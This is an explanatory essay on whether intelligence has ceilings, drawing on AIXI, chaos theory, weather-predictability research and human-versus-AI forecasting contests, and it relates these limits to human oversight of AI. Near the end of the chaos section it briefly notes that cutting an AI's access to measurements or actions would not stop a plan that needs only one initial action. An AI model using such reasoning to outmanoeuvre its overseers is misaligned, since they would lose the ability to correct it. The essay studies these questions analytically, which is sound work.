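# Limits to useful intelligence and what they mean for overseeing AI

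## What a ceiling on useful intelligence would be

Useful intelligence is the part of a system's reasoning ability that changes how well it achieves results in the world. Better reasoning helps in chess, where a program that searches deeper wins more games, but not in betting on a fair coin, where a flawless reasoner wins as often as everyone else. Researchers disagree about how much of science, business and politics resembles chess and how much resembles the coin bet. The disagreement now matters in practice because AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every task.

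Oversight means people, possibly with the help of AI tools, judging what an AI system does and being able to correct or stop it. The overseer is the person, team or trusted weaker system that does this work. An overseer can lack either the judgement or the power it requires. For example, an engineer may have the authority to reject a change to a program without understanding it, or may understand what is wrong with the change but have no way to withdraw it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system under oversight. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect specifying and overseeing tasks to become a bigger part of human jobs. They also expect a constant temptation to let AI systems run larger tasks from end to end, which would make the work harder to follow and control. How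 much harder depends partly on how large the capability gap can grow, which a ceiling on useful intelligence would limit.

### Intelligence as performance across tasks

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed a century of definitions from psychology into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, tests an agent in every environment that a computer program could describe. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, the agent replies with actions, and the rewards add up to at most 1. The score of an agent π is the sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ). V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight,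 so simple environments count the most. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical construction that weighs every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations, favours the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program computes K for every input. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that programs can approximate AIXI from below, but that brute-force versions need computing power that grows very rapidly for steady gains in score.

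The score captures breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low one. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. The score is much less useful for actual measurement because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a practical test does not follow easily from a quantity that a computer can only approach in the limit. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on their scale. Knowing that AIXI is the maximum therefore doesn't tell us how far below it people are.

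In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of intelligence as performance across environments but object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true one. Without such a weighting, "best" has no single meaning. A decision maker can rule out any action if some alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Which of the remaining actions is best depends on the state, and decision theory offers several reasonable rules for choosing among them but no uniquely optimal one. AIXI is optimal on average under its own prior weights, which is a weaker property than being unbeatable in every environment.

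Ceilings are easier to see on a single task. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which two coins are tossed and a player wins by guessing how many heads will come up. With fair coins, a player who always guesses "one" wins 50% of rounds, which is the ceiling because no strategy does better. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, and this task has none because anyone can follow that rule. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps guessing "one" wins 18% of rounds, while a player who notices the bias and switches to "two" wins 81%. Returns to intelligence (how much results improve when the agent is more intelligent) are large up to the point where the player makes that switch, and zero beyond it.

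The 81% holds only for a player who learns nothing until the coins have settled. A player with a fast camera and a good physical model of coins in flight would have a higher ceiling. A ceiling therefore depends on the information and actions a task allows, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over which of these a superintelligence could change.

### Four claims that people run together

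A hard ceiling is a level of performance that no increase in intelligence can exceed. On a podcast by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the computer scientist Narayanan argued that human writers may already be at such a ceiling, because it is unclear what a better writer would be and no text will persuade readers of something they never wanted to believe. He also argued that doctors fall short because research has taught them only so much about the body. More research would raise what doctors can achieve, so their lack of knowledge is a bottleneck rather than a hard ceiling. A bottleneck is a scarce input that holds up progress however much thinking is available.

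Diminishing returns are compatible with endless improvement. If results grow with the logarithm of ability, every tenfold rise in ability adds the same amount, without limit. If results instead follow 1 − 1/x, where x is ability, they approach 1 but never pass it. Both curves flatten, so someone who has seen only a short stretch may not be able to tell which one it is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that additional reasoning ability has diminishing returns in real-world domains, and gives this as a reason to think fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. The argument works against omnipotence, but to rule out a system far better than people it also needs a premise about how fast the returns shrink, since many small gains can add up to a large one. Returns to computing power are also different from returns to intelligence. If each step up in capability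 takes ten times the computing power of the last, intelligence is getting harder to produce, but that is little evidence of how much a given amount of it can do.

Other arguments concern speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that the pace of social transformation will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. This is compatible with AI eventually far exceeding human ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how a ceiling differs from a limit on speed. A ceiling flattens the curve of capability into a horizontal line. A cap on the amount gained per year bends the curve towards a sloping straight line, and a cap on percentage growth bends it towards an exponential. Under either cap, capability eventually exceeds any given level. Ord thinks the most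 likely source of such a cap is a minimum time for each round of AI systems building better ones. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly observes that the standard claims about superintelligence each combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale.

Some limits belong only to today's methods. Legg and Hutter remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. That was true of Deep Blue, but DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used one design to teach itself superhuman chess, shogi and Go. Genewein and colleagues likewise list the possible inadequacy of large neural networks as a bottleneck, alongside shortages of data and money, rather than as a fundamental limit, because new research could remove it. They do not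 know whether it will stop progress for years or only slow it. An argument based on what current systems get wrong can establish only a limit of today's methods.

### Where progress could level off

In his paper on AI systems that help design their own successors, Ord considers what would halt this process. He names six levels at which capability could saturate.

- Intelligence itself may run out of things to improve. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game whose rules favour the other side, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
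- Resources may cap what optimal hardware and algorithms can do. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack what a skill requires, especially knowledge that people do not put into words and knowledge of context.
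- Progress may stall earlier still, because of some defect in the AI system that started the process.

Only the first is a ceiling on intelligence itself. A new kind of chip, a new algorithm or a new source of data would lift three of the others, and expansion into space would raise the resource limit, though over very long periods. Ord concludes that runaway improvement could end far below the limits of intelligence itself, which both camps tend to miss. Writers who discuss it often assume that it would end only at those limits, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient. Two such processes with different starting points could also end at different levels of intelligence.

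Past progress is weak evidence of where AI capability will level off. In the simplest model of growth towards a plateau, capability A grows at the rate kA(1 − A/K), where K is the height of the plateau and k is the growth rate far below it. Growth is 1% slower than it would be with no plateau when A is a hundredth of K, and 10% slower when A is a tenth of K. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect a 1% difference and might well miss a 10% one, so a long run of steady exponential growth fits a plateau at a hundred times the present level about as well as one at a million times that level.

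### Limits that bind every system

Some limits apply regardless of the hardware or algorithm. Genewein and colleagues list six of them under the heading that superintelligence is neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

| Limit | What it means for any system, however intelligent |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals travel no faster than light. Erasing information costs a minimum of energy (Landauer's principle). Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. |
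| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies or societies run at the world's own pace unless a precise enough simulation can replace them. Large simulations take time too. |
| Physical manipulation | Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy. Building the rest takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance, observation and control | Knowledge is incomplete and instruments have finite precision, which limits prediction and control. |
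| Complexity theory | Some problems demand more computing steps than any machine could carry out. These results often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often do well in practice. |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem mark out questions that no single proof system or program can settle in general. |

The list comes with a warning that it does not easily show whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. A limit yields a forecast only when combined with an estimate of what the task requires. Landauer's principle gives the energy cost of erasing a bit, but not how many bits of computation, or how many years of trials, it would take to get from present medicine to a drug that stops ageing. Anyone who cites the list against a specific prediction,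 or dismisses the list, still has to supply that estimate.

### Why the choice of measure matters

The same progress can look explosive on one scale and almost finished on another. Ord's example is reliability. A system that completes 99% of its tasks correctly fails once in a hundred tasks on average. At 99.9% it fails once in a thousand, and at 99.99% once in ten thousand. Between 99% and 99.99%, reliability rises by less than one percentage point while the mean time between failures grows a hundredfold. If the system reached 100%, the mean time between failures would be infinite, which means only that the system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

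A claim of diminishing returns is incomplete unless it names its scale, and which scale to use depends on what the user cares about. For a firm that runs a million tasks, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures from 10,000 to 100. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected result of a game between them. The scale is logarithmic, so 400 more points multiply the odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant pace, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

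Ord applies the point to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress published by the evaluation group METR, which rates a system by the length of the computer tasks it can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. That last possibility matters more under a rival definition Ord discusses, in which the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires abilities. Under that definition, a program can reach the ceiling of a task and still have much room to improve in how efficiently it gets there.

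### Near human level, far above it, or uneven

The central question is where the ceilings lie. Narayanan places them close to the level of human professionals for the vast majority of tasks. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that intelligence has limits, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander quotes Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) and agrees that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for fixing the level at any particular point, including the human one. This is a sound reply to anyone who places the ceiling at human level by default, but it gives equally little support to anyone who is sure that the ceiling is a thousand times higher.

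Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. They set the bar for superintelligence well above that level, at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. In mathematics, there is already evidence against a ceiling at human level, since OpenAI's systems have produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that human mathematicians had not found. Predicting the toss of a fair coin, however, leaves no room for improvement. Both facts fit a ceiling that varies by task, but it is harder to find out how high the ceiling is for each task. An overseer needs to know this both for doing the work and for checking it, because the two ceilings may be far apart.

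## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can predict

Some systems follow simple rules and are still impossible to predict for long. In a chaotic system, two copies that start in almost the same state drift apart exponentially, which mathematicians call sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Nobody can measure a starting state perfectly, so every forecast of a chaotic system begins with a small error that keeps growing. Chaos is a strong reason to think that more intelligence soon stops helping on some tasks, because it limits even a reasoner that knows all the rules and has unlimited computing power.

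### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error δ₀ in measuring the system's state grows on average as δ₀ × e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which neighbouring states separate. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance a, which happens at time T = (1/λ) × ln(a/δ₀). If a is the typical error of a simple baseline, such as guessing the long-run average, then T is the prediction horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than that baseline.

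In a chaotic system, how far ahead anyone can predict grows only with the logarithm of how precisely they measure the starting state. If errors double every day and a forecast can tolerate an error about 1,000 times the initial one, it stays usable for ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Forecasting twenty days ahead requires measuring the starting state about 1,000 times more precisely, and thirty days requires a further factor of 1,000.

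A more intelligent forecaster may lower δ₀ by designing better instruments or extracting more from the same readings. It may also find a more accurate model of the system, which removes errors that the formula leaves out. But λ is a property of the system, so a forecaster that only observes the system cannot change it, however intelligent it is.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this logarithm to argue against unlimited headroom. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the position of every body and every force in nature and can therefore see the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that this intellect would need exact initial conditions, because in a chaotic system approximate ones do not give even an approximate forecast for long. The superintelligence they consider can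 have any amount of memory and computing power but must obey physics, so any limit on it also applies to weaker systems.

Heninger's worked example for the research group AI Impacts is a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The board is flat and frictionless, so simple geometry determines the ball's path. Two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart.

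1. A ball whose path would pass the centre of a disk at distance b strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore strike at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ).
2. A ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which turns its path by 2θ. The two paths now diverge by an angle of 2dθ.
3. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2L × dθ apart. Because cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) × db, or 5 × db.

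Each bounce thus multiplies the error by at least five. At a factor of five, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces, since 5¹² is roughly 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
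| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres (1,000 times finer) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely buys ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, more bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which rules out exact knowledge of position and velocity together. That limit is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle alone would let an 80-gram steel ball start with an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, which gives a prediction horizon of about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of real surfaces would make the prediction fail much earlier. Still, being wrong about the best possible precision by a factor of ten million changes the horizon by only ten bounces, so the argument hardly depends on the exact figure.

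Whether twelve bounces is a low limit depends on the comparison. It is nearly four times as far ahead as a player with a precision of a tenth of a millimetre can predict. Heninger allows that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but nobody will predict the thirtieth bounce.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured chaotic system that people care about. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969, Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. Air moves in whirls of many sizes, and errors can grow faster in small whirls and then spread to larger ones. In that case,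 the growth rate λ rises as the errors get smaller.

In a standard model of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread from whirls of one size to whirls twice as large falls to about 0.63 of its previous value each time the size halves. The total time for the error to reach the largest whirls is the longest step multiplied by 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 and so on, a sum that never exceeds about 2.7, however small the whirl in which the error starts. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the last, and never past that limit, whereas with a constant error growth rate λ every such gain would add the same amount of time.

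In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues distinguish a practical limit, set by today's models and measurements, from an intrinsic limit that would remain even if both were nearly perfect. They put the practical limit at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. To estimate the intrinsic limit, they ran the global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) repeatedly from starting states that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. The smaller error extended skilful forecasts by up to five days. By day 15, the runs in one winter case differed about as much as random samples of weather for that time of year. One run forecast slightly mild temperatures for northern Europe in a week when a cold surge actually arrived.

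Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, cut the initial error much further, in steps down to a thousandth of its present size, for twelve real weather situations. Forecasts gained four to five days in total, nearly all of it from the first tenfold cut. The remaining hundredfold cut would have added another eight to ten days if errors grew at a constant rate, but it added almost nothing because very small errors grow much faster, through a different process driven by the heat that condensing water releases in clouds. Both experiments assume that the computer model is perfect, so the accuracy of their figures depends on how well it represents clouds. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit somewhat later, at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics.

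Machine-learning models have improved forecasts within this limit by learning from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the centre's AI system makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than its physics-based model out to 15 days. For precipitation, this gives up to one extra day of warning. ECMWF reports gains of up to 20% on some measures for a version that runs 51 slightly different forecasts at once. Because the AI and physics-based models both start from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, the gains come from better modelling rather than better measurement.

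### Searching for a better starting state

Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test whether better initial conditions would extend the limit. Their method works in hindsight, by comparing a GraphCast forecast with the actual weather. A program calculates how each number in the starting state contributed to the error, adjusts the numbers slightly and runs the forecast again. The program starts with a two-day forecast and gradually lengthens it.

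They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they extended the search to 32 days, which required calculating to more decimal places because longer forecasts need finer adjustments. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal normal. Some statistically significant skill remained at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states allow skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks, and that the large-scale patterns of the atmosphere may be predictable for at least that long.

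Nobody can use this method to forecast next month's weather, because the search requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. It is also unclear whether the search finds the true state of the atmosphere or a false one that cancels GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, errors at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

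Their next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. They left the starting state alone and instead adjusted GraphCast separately for each forecast. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, in a model with 36.7 million, reduced ten-day errors by the same 86%. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers reduced them by 71%. In another experiment, the program changed the starting state only when the change also helped Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's improvement from changing the starting state alone then shrank from 79% to 31%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer intrinsic limit, because they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting.

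GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for this test. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit rests. They traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps show the effect. Tiny errors grew slowly in the version with 24-hour steps, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew quickly, much as they do in physics-based simulations, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) describes a similar weakness in four AI models that forecast probabilities.

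Vonich and Hakim reasonably answer that they scored their forecasts against the real atmosphere. If small errors ruined large-scale patterns within two weeks, no forecast should have followed the actual weather for a month, whatever its starting state. This argument holds only if their search for a starting state did not overfit, and their later paper leaves that open. The best estimate of how far ahead anyone can predict the weather on a particular day is therefore still two weeks or slightly more. Even a confirmed limit of 30 days would only roughly double that.

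### Skill that does not need a long forecast

Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in a chaotic system, because planning depends on prediction. They add that it does not become useless. Its usefulness depends on whether success requires a long forecast, which it often doesn't.

Some people are much better at pinball than others, although none of them can predict a long series of bounces. Heninger raises this objection himself. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. They score mostly in the parts of the board where the motion is predictable, and they keep the ball away from the rest. The limit on predicting the ball is therefore different from the limit on scoring points. Chaos rules out one way of scoring, and the maximum score depends on what other ways the board allows.

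A player who could nudge the ball in flight would not even need to avoid the disks. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm. After one bounce the error has grown to about 0.5 mm, which is still tiny compared with a disk. The camera then measures the ball's position again, and a small push puts it back on course. This player never has to predict more than a bounce or so ahead, however long the game lasts. The sensitivity even helps, because it magnifies the effect of each push as well as the errors. But since errors grow fivefold per bounce, the player needs at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of new information about the ball at every bounce.

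People balance a broom on one palm in the same way, without knowing where the broom will be in a minute. Engineers can also change a system so that it stops being chaotic. A double pendulum, which is two rods hinged end to end, swings chaotically when left alone, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright.

Feedback works only when sensors can keep up with the errors and there is a way to push back hard enough to correct them. Weather forecasters have the sensors but cannot control the atmosphere. They can, however, keep restarting their forecasts from new data. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines new observations with a short-range forecast to produce the starting state for the next forecast. A ship's captain who receives a new five-day forecast every morning can steer around storms for two months, although nobody could have predicted two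 months of weather. A farmer who has to choose a crop once, in spring, benefits much less from the updates.

Averages often stay predictable for longer than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of the physics-based system from week two to week six. In late November, the model forecast a Christmas week about 1 °C warmer than normal for most of Europe. ECMWF describes such a forecast as a shift in likelihood, because most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks.

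In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore details that nobody can forecast weeks ahead. Overall, it performed about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system, and it did better on several measures in weeks five and six. The improvement came from choosing better what to predict about a chaotic system, a benefit of intelligence that the horizon formula leaves out.

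Even averages are hard to forecast for some systems. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and that other systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. Whether societies and markets behave like this is a separate question.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Another objection is that the argument from chaos is not specific to superintelligence. The reasoning is that chaos is common and plans depend on predictions, so there is a limit to what planning can achieve. Before humans existed, someone could have used it to argue that no animal would ever do much better than a chimpanzee, yet humans went on to build cities and weather satellites in the same chaotic world. To place the limit just above human ability, the argument also needs the premise that people have already found most of the predictable structure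 in the world.

Weather forecasting is evidence against that premise. Besides the three days of extra range, Zhang and colleagues report that forecasts of the paths of Atlantic tropical cyclones were more accurate five days ahead in 2016 than two days ahead in 1990. Machine learning then found more structure in weather records that meteorologists had studied for years. Governments have spent heavily on weather forecasting for decades, so less-studied fields may have more left to discover, although nobody has measured how much.

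The objection doesn't affect the pinball calculation. A chimpanzee, a physicist and a superintelligence would all fail to predict the thirtieth bounce, however much they differ in other ways. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room for better performance, and they claim to have proved a low limit on performance only for particular tasks.

Chaos therefore limits how far ahead anyone can forecast particular events in a system they can watch but not influence. For daily weather in the mid-latitudes, human forecasters using computers are already within about a week of that limit. Chaos also rules out any plan that relies on a long, exact chain of events in a chaotic system with no chance to correct it. Intelligence above the human level could still be useful, because a more capable planner may find more predictable routes to a goal and correct its course more skilfully. To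 make those corrections, the planner needs continued access to measurements and to some means of acting. An overseer might be able to cut off that access, but doing so would not stop a plan that needed only a single action at the start, once that action had been taken.

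## Forecasting, strategy and persuasion in human affairs

Nobody can model a company or an election with equations as good as those for the atmosphere, so researchers have to judge how predictable human affairs are from how well people and machines forecast them. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that future AI systems will process information far better than people, but doubt that this would make the systems far better strategists.

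### Skill and the planning horizon

Barak and Edelman sketch a curve of how much skill a forecaster needs to predict events at each distance into the future about as well as anyone could. The curve rises at first because events a little further off are more uncertain, and predicting them well takes more skill and data. It falls beyond the prediction horizon, where only a simple rule of thumb is left, which takes little skill to apply. Extra ability helps most at intermediate distances. The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to skip the questions that a simple rule answers and those that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences in the present can have large effects later, not that societies meet the formal definition of chaos.

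Barak and Edelman conclude from this curve that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An inspector can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but a company can judge a ten-year strategy only by carrying it out. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If an AI adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to win market share, the human can check that reasoning. The all-AI firm's advantage would have to come from plans like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The rules of chess stay fixed while such a plan unfolds, but in business, surprises would make most of the tree irrelevant, and the board would have to follow the plan on trust. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI with long-term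 goals to have no significant advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

They also argue that long-term strategy is hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and one action in a hundred leads to a dead end. It reaches the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time, but the end of a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. This limit applies to one training method, and developers can get around it by rewarding intermediate steps or training in a good simulation, where one exists.

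The argument about the curve is more general, but it concerns a single forecast of a distant event. Chief executives rarely commit to an exact ten-year sequence of moves. They decide, look at the results and decide again, much as a pinball player can correct the ball after each bounce. A leader who judges each coming quarter a little better than rivals could be far ahead after ten years without making a ten-year forecast. Occupation is also a rough guide to how far ahead people plan. One reader of the essay objected that scientists pursue very long programmes, citing Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which succeeded only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

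### What the Swedish army's tests show about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
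| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the chief executives of large firms score below doctors while earning three times as much. Given how much companies pay chief executives, Barak and Edelman find it implausible that they would do better by hiring cleverer ones.

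In the same table, however, the average score among chief executives rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. Running a larger firm involves more people and probably longer plans, so on Barak and Edelman's account the scores should not rise.

Selection explains much of the gap between leaders and doctors. Medical schools choose largely by grades, which track test scores closely. Boards and voters also look for experience, stamina, ambition, charm and connections, and many owners of small firms appointed themselves. Suppose success as a leader depended equally on 16 unrelated traits, and companies picked the best 0.1% of people overall. Those chosen would average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability, but only 3.37/√16, or 0.84, on each trait. This is almost exactly the score of the Swedish chief executives, although the model gives cognitive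 ability as much weight as any other trait. In the model, four more standard deviations of ability would raise a leader's overall suitability by one standard deviation. The real number of traits is unknown, so the model doesn't show that ability matters this much, only that a modest average is compatible with a large effect.

Human scores also cover a narrow range. Nearly everyone lies within three standard deviations of the mean, reads at roughly the same speed and can be in only one place at a time. Barak and Edelman themselves estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, so a training set of a trillion tokens would take that worker 500,000 years. Comparing Swedish executives with Swedish doctors can't show how much a difference of that size would matter. The data are still evidence against the idea that strategy is purely a test of reasoning,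 which the highest scorers would always win.

### Two predictions about human limits

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a bolder claim that others could test. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that machines can far surpass people at only a few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess is one, because speed matters so much there. In many other areas they see a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and they think human performance is already close to that limit. They name two such areas:

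- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

They admit that the wording does not make clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

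Earlier research gives some support to the idea that irreducible error is high. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15. The teams used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000, with almost 13,000 variables on each family up to age nine. The organisers withheld the age-15 outcomes for some of the families. Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's job loss. A simple regression using four variables did almost as well.

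A great deal of data and many kinds of machine learning improved little on a rule of thumb. But the teams had answers for only about half of the families, and far more variables than families, which made weak patterns hard to find. The survey may also have missed things that mattered. The Challenge therefore indicates a limit on what those methods could learn from that data set, and a better forecaster with better data may be able to do much better.

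### Forecasting contests between people and machines

Testing forecasts on events that have already happened is risky, because an AI system may have seen the answer in its training data or find it in a search. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives reasons to doubt published claims that AI has matched or beaten superforecasters: the papers rely on questions already resolved, and many report that answers leaked. Contests about future events avoid this problem.

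The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such contests between AI systems, or bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects from elections to Tesla's car deliveries, and the professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It used the other questions to pick the ten best bots and combined their forecasts into a single team forecast. The bot team's score is zero if the two teams do equally well and negative if the professionals do better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest round.

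| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the professionals were easily beating the bots, which showed no clear improvement. A year later the gap had almost closed. The best individual people still have an edge over the best individual bots, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

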